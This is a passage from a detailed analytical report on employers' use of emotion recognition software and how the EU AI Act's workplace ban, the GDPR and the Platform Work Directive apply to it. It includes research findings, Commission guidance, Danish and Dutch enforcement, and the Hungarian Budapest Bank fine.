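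Two Black women whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed had to stay positive with customers or patients who insulted them because of their race, while software monitored whether they did. Both said they tried to treat their calmness as a way of challenging prejudice. A score based only on a worker's manner does not reflect how hard the conversation was, so staff who receive more abuse have to work harder for the same score.

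The people at greatest risk are not always the most worried. *Feeling unheard* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 600 Americans about emotion AI in 11 settings, including work. Comfort was low in every setting and even lower among people with disabilities, but people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, though not in job interviews. Rainie and colleagues found a similar pattern by income. Among people with lower incomes, 70 per cent expected workers to feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to analyse how they did their jobs, compared with 90 per cent of people with upper incomes. Employers therefore cannot take a lack of complaints from a group as evidence that the software treats that group well.

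### When workers accept it

People's comfort with emotion monitoring depends heavily on its purpose. Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* analysed comfort ratings from 300 people in a survey's representative sample and 385 from minority groups. Corvite and colleagues analysed written answers from the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Ratings were generally unfavourable, but they were better for some purposes, such as mental health support for groups of staff and workplace safety, and worse for medical diagnosis by an employer. Ratings also differed between people who trusted their employer with sensitive information and those who did not.

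In the scenarios, workers had consented and the employer kept the data confidential. Real workplaces often offer weaker protections, as the call centre with the compulsory consent form did, so these ratings probably overstate how acceptable such systems would be in practice.

People from minority groups were more concerned about privacy than the general sample, but also more positive about purposes that would improve support and access to care. Both views make sense for someone who needs help and has found it hard to get. One respondent with a mental health condition hoped that a system would notice a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder "before I do", leaving time to act. Software could give that warning to the worker alone, but in every workplace scenario in the survey the employer did the detecting, so the survey did not measure how many people would want a private version.

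### What research on other monitoring adds

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, long before most employers could buy emotion recognition. Ravid, White and colleagues pooled the results of such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. They found that monitored workers reported more stress whatever form the monitoring took, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. Workers had more positive attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, also note that some studies have found gains where monitoring was meant to develop and support staff.

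Some research on monitoring covers the channels that emotion recognition uses. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring by camera, data entry, chat and phone recording was associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker emotional attachment to the employer. The survey cannot show that monitoring was the cause, since people who dislike their job may also notice the monitoring more.

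The findings on workers' attitudes to ordinary monitoring probably apply to emotion recognition too. Attitudes to emotion recognition seem likely to be worse, because it is more invasive than counting calls and workers often do not know that it is happening. The findings on performance are harder to apply. A call-centre agent can check a report that she took 40 calls and decide to take 45, but she can't check a label of "disengaged", which does not tell her what to change. However, an agent whose employer already records every call may lose less when software starts to analyse them than a teacher who had never been filmed at work.

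A randomised trial that tested MetLife's claim about customer satisfaction could also measure how emotion recognition affects workers' stress, sick leave, resignations and pay. The surveys and interviews described here did not measure these effects. Corvite and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to act as they say they would in imagined scenarios, which gives some reason to believe the respondents who expected to fake a smile. That evidence doesn't show how many workers have lost pay or a promotion because of an emotion score, and workers who never learn that the score exists can't report it.

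## What the EU ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, whether or not anyone can prove harm such as lost pay or a missed promotion. Article 5 also bans manipulative AI, but only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on emotion recognition was a late addition. Wolters Kluwer notes that the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, left it out of its 2021 draft. It applies when four conditions hold at once:

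1. Somebody supplies an AI system in the EU or uses one there.
2. The system serves to infer emotions.
3. The person concerned is in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. The system is not there for medical or safety reasons.

The ban applies separately to the provider and the employer, so a vendor can break it by selling a system that no employer has switched on yet. Giving the software away also counts as supplying it, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

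The article leaves a lot open, and regulators mostly follow the interpretation in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which cover emotion recognition in about ten pages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the ban means, so a court could reject any of the interpretations below.

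The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. In a covering communication, *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), it postponed formal adoption because the translations would take time. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, dates the adoption to July 2025, and the Bundesnetzagentur says all language versions have been available since 29 July 2025.

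The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines since February 2025. Its May 2026 review of the Act's bans still referred to that version. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, added bans on other subjects, and Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the guidelines do not cover them.

### Weak science and unequal power

The Act's preamble is made up of numbered paragraphs called recitals, which help courts interpret the law but do not lay down rules. Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak, for much the same reasons that the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues gives. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, who could be treated unfavourably as a result.

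Weak science and unequal power support different rules. Software that misreads an agent's face will misread a customer's just as badly, so weak science alone can't explain why the ban protects the agent and not the customer. Unequal power explains the difference, because the customer can leave. Unequal power would also justify the ban if the software became accurate, since accurate readings can harm workers too.

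### What counts as an emotion

Recital 18 lists eleven emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. Of Ekman's six basic emotions, only fear is missing, but the list is a set of examples, and the European Commission wants regulators to interpret emotion broadly. Software that labels a worker's attitude as angry based on her voice is inferring an emotion, so a vendor can't escape the ban by calling the output an "attitude".

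The same recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the guidelines exclude sickness too. The recital also excludes the detection of obvious expressions and movements, such as a frown, a wave of the hand or a raised voice, unless they are used to infer an emotion.

In one of the Commission's examples, a television broadcaster counts how many times its newsreaders smile at the camera. This is not emotion recognition, but it would be if the software inferred that a newsreader was happy. Software that infers an employee is angry towards customers because she frowns or doesn't smile also counts as emotion recognition.

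This distinction fits the scientific evidence but is less effective at preventing harm. A manager who takes a low smile count as proof of a bad attitude makes the same mistake the software would have made, but the ban applies only to AI systems. An employer who buys a smile counter for that purpose might still violate the ban, because the exclusion no longer applies once somebody uses the expressions to infer emotions, and neither the recital nor the guidelines specify that the software must make that inference.

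If a call centre in the EU used the product that MetLife's agents used in Rhode Island, the ban could cover some of its cues and not others. The speedometer measured only speech. The coffee-cup "energy cue" would be legal if it detected fatigue, but probably not if it detected a lack of enthusiasm. The empathy cue appears to be a judgement of the agent's attitude, so the ban would probably cover it.

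*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, criticises this part of the law for two gaps. Software can mistake facial signs of pain and fatigue for emotions, and neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion. The ban probably covers mood, at least where a system infers it for a particular person. The guidelines treat a system that monitors the "emotional tone" of a team's video calls as prohibited, and emotional tone is closer to a mood than to a single emotion.

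### Whether the ban is limited to biometric data

Article 5(1)(f) bans "AI systems to infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. It does not use the term "emotion recognition system", which Article 3(39) defines as a system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data".

The European Commission nevertheless limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. The Act's rules for high-risk systems and its duty to inform people both use the term "emotion recognition system", which the Act defines by the use of biometric data, and the Commission thinks the ban should have a similar scope. The Bundesnetzagentur reads the ban the same way. Recital 44 gives this interpretation some support, because its warning about discrimination concerns systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data.

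One argument against the limit is that the legislators had a defined term available and chose other words, and lawyers usually take a difference in wording to be deliberate. Another is that a worker whose employer analyses her messages has no more power than one whose employer analyses her voice. But without the limit, the ban would cover a lot of ordinary software. For example, an email program that warned an employee that a colleague's message sounded annoyed would be inferring the emotion of a person at work. The Commission's interpretation is the safer guide to what regulators will do, but the article's text does not require it.

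The Commission interprets biometric data broadly for the purposes of the ban. It includes the face, voice, posture and gait, eye movements, heartbeat, brain signals and the way someone types, but not the content of what they type. If an employee writes "fine, I'll do it" to her manager, the ban would cover software that infers irritation from how hard and fast she hits the keys, but not software that infers it from the words.

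The ban is limited to systems that use biometric data, so it leaves out those that analyze only text. Text was the most common input in the patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi studied, and Aware sells software that monitors Slack messages for sentiment. Horiuchi compares two versions of a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable, one based on brain signals recorded by a wearable device and the other on the applicant's writing and old online posts. The two scores are equally accurate and lead the same employer to the same hiring decision. Under the Commission's guidelines, the EU bans only the first.

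There are reasons to treat words and bodily signals differently. Horiuchi accepts that recording brain signals can be invasive and hard to avoid, and people have more control over their words than over their pulse. That argument is weaker for an employee who has to use the company's chat program all day, because she can't avoid writing even though she can choose her words.

The ban could shrink further if courts adopt a narrower definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement, and the Commission applies that definition to the ban. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that Recital 14 calls for interpreting the Act's concept of biometric data in the light of the GDPR's. If a court took that to mean that identification is necessary,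 the ban would not cover many emotion recognition systems, since software can label a voice "angry" without being able to identify the speaker. That would defeat most of the ban's purpose, so a court has good reason to side with the Commission.

### Whether intentions count

The definition in Article 3(39) covers intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. It is therefore unclear whether the ban applies to software that detects from an employee's face during video calls that she intends to resign, an example given by the Future of Privacy Forum.

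The European Commission thinks the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, because it reads the ban together with the definition of an emotion recognition system and refers throughout to "emotions or intentions". The German regulator and the Dutch data protection authority do the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which itself considers the ban narrower than the definition. All of the examples in Recital 18 are reactions to past events, whereas an intention is about the future, and nobody has explained how to tell the two apart. The Commission gives the example of a system that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent, which mixes an emotion with a prediction.

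If the narrower interpretation is right, software that predicts resignations from faces would still meet the definition in Article 3(39), so the Act would treat it as high-risk and employers could use it subject to conditions. In many cases the choice of interpretation would make no difference, because a system will often infer that someone wants to leave by inferring that they are unhappy. It would matter for a neural network that estimates the chance of resignation directly from video, without producing an emotion label.

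The ban mentions only inferring emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems also includes identifying them. The Commission treats both as banned. It describes identifying as matching a face or voice to an emotion programmed in advance, and inferring as working out the emotion by other means, such as machine learning. If only inferring were banned, a vendor could avoid the ban by using an older, cruder method.

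### Who is at work

The European Commission interprets the workplace as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for an employer or another organisation. Shops, warehouses, museums, building sites and cars can be workplaces. Contractors, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed have the same protection as employees. The ban also covers job applicants and people on probation, so video interviews that score a candidate's facial expressions or tone of voice are illegal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch authority says the ban covers people working from home.

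The ban applies on similar terms to schools, universities and training centres, including in their admissions decisions. A language-learning app that reads emotions is legal for someone studying alone, but a school can't require its students to use it.

The Commission excludes customers from the ban, even though a customer in a shop is literally in a workplace, because the ban is meant to address unequal power at work and in education. A call centre may use voice analysis to track whether callers are angry, for example to help its agents cope, but it may not use webcams and voice analysis to track whether the agents are angry. A supermarket may not track whether its cashiers are happy, but it may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided that it doesn't also track employees and has sufficient safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the guidelines,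 with some justification, for dealing only superficially with spaces that employees and customers share.

The ban, as the Commission interprets it, does not apply if a manager marks an agent down because her callers often sounded angry at the end of calls, since nobody has inferred the agent's own emotions. She could be worse off than if she were scored on her own voice, because she has even less control over how her callers sound.

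Some emotion recognition systems unavoidably film staff. For example, cameras that look for aggressive fans at a football stadium will also film the security guards. The Commission considers such systems outside the ban because their primary objective is not to assess employees' emotions. Organisations that use them must still try to avoid screening employees and make sure that the system does not adversely affect them.

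One exception in the guidelines for emotion recognition aimed at staff has no obvious basis in the article. A call centre may use it for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources, can't influence assessment or promotion, and have no effect on the working relationship. MetLife's use of Cogito would not have met those terms because supervisors could see agents' totals. A version that showed the cues only to the agent and then deleted them might meet them.

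### Medical and safety reasons

The article exempts systems intended for "medical or safety reasons", and the European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. Therapeutic use must involve a medical device with the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, so a shop can't justify monitoring its cashiers for nervousness as a precaution against theft.

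The ban's exception for medical or safety reasons does not cover general wellbeing. The Commission says that employers may not monitor stress levels across the workplace, and that systems intended to detect burnout or depression among staff, or to measure their motivation or job satisfaction, remain prohibited. This rules out the purpose that vendors most often present as benefiting workers. The Commission's reading is stricter than the article's wording requires, because depression is a medical condition and an employer could argue that detecting it is a medical reason. The Commission answers that exceptions to a ban meant to protect fundamental rights should be narrow. The evidence that such systems measure wellbeing badly also supports a narrow reading.

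An employer may use a device or digital assistant to measure employees' anxiety or boredom only if stress or lack of concentration would pose a specific danger, as it might for someone who works with dangerous machinery or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge the person's performance.

Medical reasons can include helping employees with autism and making work more accessible to people who are blind or deaf. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that an emotion recognition system could help an employee understand colleagues' emotions. The software would analyse the colleagues' faces or voices for the benefit of the employee using it. The Commission doesn't discuss whether those colleagues, who are also at work, should have a say.

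An employer who relies on either exception has to show an explicit need that nothing less intrusive would meet. The employer's own wishes don't count as a need. The system should be limited in time, scale and the number of people it covers, and the Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion on the specific use beforehand. Where EU employment law requires it, the employer must also consult the workers or their representatives.

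### A meeting assistant in three versions

Suppose a company in Dublin uses a meeting assistant that gives each participant in a video call an engagement score, which managers can look up. Engagement is not on Recital 18's list of emotions, so the company may argue that it isn't one. That argument works if the score only measures how long each person spoke, but it probably fails if the score estimates how interested they were, because the European Commission treats measuring employees' boredom, or students' interest and attention, as prohibited.

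The table shows how the guidelines would apply to a score that estimates interest, with a simple count of speaking time for comparison.

| What the assistant analyses | What it reports | Under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Interest, 4 out of 10 | Banned |
| Transcript | Interest, 4 out of 10 | Outside the ban |
| Tone of voice and transcript | Interest, 4 out of 10 | Banned |
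| Timing of speech only | Spoke for 3 of 40 minutes | Outside the ban, because it infers no emotion |

The version that uses tone of voice is the easiest to classify. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices include an almost identical system, which identifies emotions from voices and images in a hybrid team's video calls. The Commission prohibits it while accepting that such a system would typically serve to improve social awareness and prevent conflict, so good intentions don't exempt the company from the ban.

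The version that uses only the transcript falls outside the ban because it analyses content. *Hot take*, a blog post by the company BLUESKEYE AI, argues that a transcript is itself biometric data because software produces it by processing somebody's voice. The post adds that a transcript keeps much of the information in the voice, and that people's behavioural characteristics can be derived from what they say. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, since it defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing relating to, among other things, behavioural characteristics. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns the tone of a written article, which did not have to be transcribed from speech.

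Even so, the argument is too broad. If words count as biometric data because they reveal how a person behaves, then so do emails, and the Commission's distinction between how someone types and what she types disappears. A regulator who follows the guidelines is unlikely to accept the argument, but a worker's lawyer could still make it in court.

The ban still applies if the system combines voice and transcript, because it would be inferring interest partly from biometric data. This is true even if the voice contributes little to the score, and it is hard to show how much each input contributes in a network that mixes sound and words at several layers. The obvious way to comply is to remove the voice analysis and keep the transcript. The score might be about as good without the voice, since El-Tawil and colleagues' transcript models did roughly as well as their sound models on valence. The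 managers in Dublin would then see much the same scores for the same people, and this ban would allow it.

### An assistant that notices frustration

The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool meant for transcribing meetings. The same question could arise with a voice assistant that a company bought to answer questions about expenses and holidays. For example, an employee might ask it sharply, for the third time, why her claim has failed, and the assistant might apologise for the frustration and offer to pass her to a person.

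The definition in Article 3(39) supports leaving the assistant out, because it describes systems "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, and the assistant's purpose is to answer questions. The company could make a weaker argument from the stadium cameras, which the Commission excludes because assessing employees is not their primary objective. The comparison is weak because the cameras are aimed at fans and film the guards by accident, whereas the assistant talks to the employee herself.

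Other parts of the guidelines suggest that the ban covers it. The European Commission says that the bans apply to general-purpose AI as well as to systems built for one task, and that employers should not use a general-purpose system that can infer emotions at work unless an exception applies. Read strictly, this would rule out many capable voice assistants. It more plausibly means that employers should not use that ability on their staff, but the Commission has not explained what counts as using it when an assistant infers emotions unprompted.

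The provider's duties are lighter. The Commission accepts that a provider may not know where a customer will use the system or whether an exception applies. It says the provider can exclude the prohibited use in its terms and explain the restriction in its instructions. If the provider learns that a customer is misusing the system, it should act, but it does not have to monitor all its customers.

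Whether the ban applies also depends on how the assistant receives the employee's question. If she types it, the assistant has only her words, and the ban does not apply. The same is probably true if the assistant turns her speech into text before the language model processes it. Some newer assistants process the sound directly, so her tone of voice, which is biometric data, can affect the answer. Two assistants that give her the same apology could therefore have a different legal status, and she could not tell which one she was talking to.

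Whether the inference is stored or shared probably matters most. If the assistant records "frustrated" beside an employee's name, or sends her manager a weekly report on morale, the company is using AI to infer employees' emotions from their voices, and having bought the assistant for another purpose is a poor defence. If the assistant only softens its reply and keeps nothing, a regulator would have little reason to object. The Commission's allowance for private training suggests that it worries mainly about results that reach people with power over the worker. But that allowance is an example in a non-binding document, and the article itself has no exception for inferences that nobody keeps.

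Intentions complicate this further, because a voice assistant has to work out what the employee wants, which is an intention in the ordinary sense. If the ban covers intentions, as the Commission believes, it can't sensibly cover this one, because that would outlaw voice assistants at work. The usual answer is that the assistant learns what the employee wants from her words, not from how she sounds. That distinction is less clear for a model that processes the sound as a whole than for one that works from a transcript.

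### What applies outside the ban

The Act treats emotion recognition systems that use biometric data as high-risk if the ban does not cover them. These include systems aimed at customers and those that employers use under the medical and safety exceptions. The European Commission lists risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems. In some cases, the organisation that uses the system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

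These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Until then, a call centre in the EU can analyse its callers' emotions without meeting these duties.

Article 50(3) requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, including callers. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The notice must come no later than the first interaction or exposure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and must be clear and distinguishable, according to another firm, Covington. The duty falls on the user of the system, not its developer. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* describes that user as any organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, or any individual who does so professionally. The Commission published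 its final guidelines on Article 50 less than two weeks before the duty began, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. A notice protects callers less than a ban would, although they can hang up when they hear it.

A person who uses emotion recognition for purely private reasons, such as an autistic person who wants help reading faces, has no duties under the Act, but the company that supplies the software still has to meet the high-risk requirements.

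Most of these rules do not cover text analysis. Software that infers emotions from messages or transcripts is not an emotion recognition system under Article 3(39), so neither the high-risk category for emotion recognition nor the duty to inform people under Article 50(3) applies to it. An employer who uses it to evaluate staff may still have a high-risk system, because the Act has a separate high-risk category for AI used to manage workers. The provider of a chatbot must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, but Article 50(3) does not require it to tell them that the system also infers their emotions from their words. EU data protection law and the Act's ban on harmful manipulation can still apply.

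The European Commission has considered widening the ban. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation in the summer of 2025 that drew 547 responses. Many of the suggestions on biometrics were to broaden the ban on emotion recognition, and several respondents wanted it to cover sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for this because there was no evidence that the high-risk rules failed to protect people's rights. That was a weak reason, since those rules had not started to apply and could not have failed yet. The Commission flagged the subject for further consideration and says it will monitor AI companions, which may be high-risk if they include emotion recognition.

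Changing Article 5 would take new EU legislation, but national governments can act sooner. Article 2(11) allows them to keep or adopt laws on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does, and the guidelines give the example of a country that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. A government could use the same provision to stop employers from inferring emotions from their workers' messages.

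## How the EU ban is enforced and what data protection law adds

The AI Act leaves enforcement of the ban to national governments, which each name one or more market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale and in use. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but the Act's provisions on fines did not apply until 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for naming the authorities. In the six months between, a worker could ask a national court to apply the ban, but no authority could fine the employer under the Act.

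### Powers and fines

Most of the authorities' powers come from a 2019 EU regulation on product checks. The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and order a company to stop selling a system. They can also buy a product under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works, which could be useful because many vendors avoid the word "emotion" and may disclose little on their websites about what their software infers.

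Anyone, including a trade union, can complain to an authority, but workers often do not know that the software exists. An authority that waits for complaints will therefore probably miss most cases.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A retailer with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 140 million euros, and a start-up with a turnover of 3 million euros could be fined at most 210,000 euros. The lower limit matters because many vendors are start-ups, although an order to withdraw its only product would hurt a start-up more than the fine.

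These amounts are maximums, and the authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether other regulators have already fined the company for the same conduct. Each government decides whether public bodies can be fined. If the employer is an EU institution, the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the ban, and the maximum fine is 1.5 million euros.

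### The first Danish inspections

Denmark's three market surveillance authorities are the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the data protection authority (Datatilsynet) and the Court Administration, according to *EU AI Act implementation*. The agency's main guidance on the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, describes how their supervision is divided. The agency supervises the ban on emotion recognition, along with those on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring and the mass scraping of face images. Datatilsynet supervises the bans on predicting crimes and on sorting people by their biometric data.

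The guidance also says that the bans mostly cover particular uses of otherwise lawful systems. An inspector who finds voice analysis software in a call centre therefore has to establish whose voices it analyses and for what purpose.

In September 2026 Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. The inspections are not evidence that any Danish telemarketer was analysing its agents' emotions. Inspectors may have been checking for emotion recognition, since telemarketing firms commonly record their staff's calls, but they could equally have been looking for manipulative sales techniques, which the agency also supervises.

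Companies had some warning, because in October 2025 the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen had issued separate guidance on emotion recognition, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, which reduces the article to three conditions. A 2024 draft of Denmark's AI law, on file at the Danish parliament, let the authorities bring in independent experts, ask the police for help and publish their decisions on prohibited practices. Published decisions would be especially useful for this ban because its interpretation still depends so much on the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

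An employer who analyses staff's voices can also break data protection law, which in Denmark is enforced by a different regulator, Datatilsynet. NJORD's *The Danish Data Protection Agency steps up supervision of employee monitoring* reports that Datatilsynet chose new technologies for monitoring and control, including AI tools, as a focus for 2026. Two authorities could therefore visit the same call centre and examine the same recordings under different laws.

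### The Dutch consultation

On 31 October 2024, the department for the coordination of algorithmic oversight at the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), asked for comments on its interpretation of the ban. It read the ban as covering systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The article's wording includes neither intentions nor the limit to biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines, published three months later, also limited the ban to biometric data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the AP also applied the ban to distance learning and to applications for jobs or courses.

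One response, *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and campaigning group. EPIC called for banning emotion recognition everywhere, arguing that the technology does harm whether or not it works. It also asked who should be held responsible for a violation, since an employer may have believed a vendor's misleading advertising. The Act partly settles this by applying the ban to vendor and employer separately, so an authority can pursue both, but it gives the worker no right to compensation from either.

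EPIC also argued that emotion recognition violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it is neither necessary nor proportionate. It added that many systems are trained on faces scraped unlawfully from the internet, and that passing an alert to a third party needs its own legal justification. EPIC is right about alerts, but its broader claim that emotion recognition violates the GDPR goes further than the Hungarian data protection authority did in the best-known case on the subject.

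### Budapest Bank

The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the ban cites no fine under Article 5(1)(f). It instead discusses an older GDPR penalty, which the Hungarian data protection authority (NAIH) imposed on Budapest Bank in a decision of 8 February 2022. The NAIH's summary appears in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

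The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the customer's emotional state. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) adds that the software also registered silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used this ranking to choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

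The bank also used the results to rate the quality of its employees' work and to try to make them more efficient, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, and the authority opened it only because it had come across the software in a different procedure.

Customers did not know that software was analysing their emotions. The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention but contained nothing of substance about voice analysis. The bank said that telling callers would have made each call's introduction too long. It had no technical means of letting anyone object, and the authority found that the bank had known this from the start. The bank also argued that the software held no identifiable personal data. The authority rejected this because each call had a unique number that could be traced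 to the customer.

The bank had assessed the risks as high, but its safeguards existed only on paper. The authority also doubted that the software suited its purpose. According to the summary, the results of such a system are hard to confirm and may be biased. Lewis Silkin reports that these doubts counted against the bank when the authority weighed the bank's interests against its customers' rights, since a tool that works poorly cannot justify much intrusion.

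The bank had measured employees' performance from their voices without any safeguards. The authority wanted a separate weighing of interests for employees, because they are subordinate to the bank and therefore vulnerable. The AI Act's preamble later gave similar reasoning for the ban.

Lewis Silkin's lawyers criticised the authority for treating the bank's ranking as an automated decision. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Employees chose whom to call, but the authority reasoned that the ranking had influenced them. The objection has some force, but the official summary does not list the article containing this right among the breaches, so the fine did not depend on it. The Court of Justice of the EU has since taken a similar view to the authority's, holding in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score is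 itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that logic, an emotion score that largely determines a bonus would also count as an automated decision, even if a manager signs it off.

The fine was 250 million forints, or between 650,000 and 700,000 euros depending on the exchange rate, which was at most 3.5 per cent of the maximum the GDPR allowed. CMS lists it as Hungary's highest GDPR fine, and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court upheld the decision.

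The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotional state and to continue its other processing only if that complied with the GDPR. It also told the bank to inform its employees and to process only as much of their data as its purpose required. CMS notes that the authority did not declare AI analysis of recorded calls unlawful in general, so a bank could still search its calls for keywords.

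The AI Act would now ban the analysis of staff in this case if the software inferred their emotions, whatever safeguards were in place. The ban does not cover the analysis of customers, which drew most of the authority's criticism. Customers still depend mainly on the GDPR for protection.

### What the GDPR requires of employers

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it covers emotion labels that software derives from voices, faces or chat messages. It is therefore the main EU law on emotion recognition from text, which the ban does not cover. The GDPR does not prohibit emotion recognition, but an employer needs a legal basis for it, such as the worker's consent or the employer's legitimate interests. An employment contract rarely provides one, because an employer can pay people and plan their shifts without knowing how they feel.

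An employer can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the worker's rights do not outweigh it. For example, a call centre might label its agents' messages "frustrated" or "calm" to improve its service. Better service is a genuine interest, but necessity is harder to show, because the call centre could coach agents on what they wrote without inferring how they felt. Necessity is harder still to show if the labels are often wrong, so the evidence on how poorly expressions match feelings is legally relevant.

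Consent is valid only if it is freely given. The GDPR's preamble says that it should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent describe it as a doubtful basis for most processing of employees' data. An employee may fear the consequences of refusing even if nobody threatens her. The call-centre representative had to sign a consent form for camera tracking to keep his job, and that consent would be invalid in the EU. Consent can work where refusing has no adverse consequences, for example if an agent chooses to switch on a tool whose results only she can see.

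CMS interprets the Budapest Bank decision as suggesting that only informed and freely given consent could justify this kind of voice analysis. If so, most employers would have no legal basis for it, since their workers can seldom consent freely. But the case was mostly about customers, and other authorities may well accept legitimate interests as a legal basis for a narrow purpose such as keeping drivers awake.

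An employer must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out measures against the risks. Where appropriate, the employer should ask the workers or their representatives for their views. If the risk remains high, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the processing begins. In its assessment, Budapest Bank identified the risks but offered no real measures against them, and it denied that the software made automated decisions.

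#### Two definitions of biometric data

The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data but defines it more narrowly than the AI Act does. Voice recordings that software analyses for anger usually don't qualify, because the software is not used to identify the speaker. The NAIH treated Budapest Bank's voice data as ordinary personal data.

Because of this difference, recordings from the same microphone could count as biometric data under one law but not the other. The difference affects what an employer has to prove. An employer needs a legal basis to use any personal data, but for the specially protected categories it also needs one of a short list of exceptions, which does not include a general business interest.

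Some emotion labels also have special protection under the GDPR because they are health data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. If software marks an employee as "probably depressed" based on her emails, she has a good argument that the label is health data, however the software arrived at it. A label such as "irritated" is much less likely to qualify. An employer that uses such software to support workers' mental health may therefore face stricter rules than one that uses it only to check whether they sound cheerful.

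#### What a worker can do

The GDPR also gives workers rights they can use themselves. A worker can ask for a copy of the data her employer holds on her, including any scores, and so find out whether she has been scored. She can object to processing based on legitimate interests, complain to the data protection authority and claim compensation in court for damage she has suffered.

Correcting a label is harder. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but an employer could argue that "angry" records how the agent sounded to the software, and so is accurate even if she was calm. No objective test can show what she felt, so she may have to settle for adding her own statement to the file. That would at least give a supervisor viewing the dashboard a reason to doubt the label.

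### Platform workers

People who find work through an app, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, have stronger protection. Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, bans digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". The ban protects the self-employed as well as employees and applies from the start of recruitment. The table compares it with the other two laws.

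| | AI Act ban | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Workers, job applicants, students | Anyone whose data an organisation processes | People who work through a digital platform |
| Emotion inferred from face or voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Allowed with a legal basis and safeguards | Banned |
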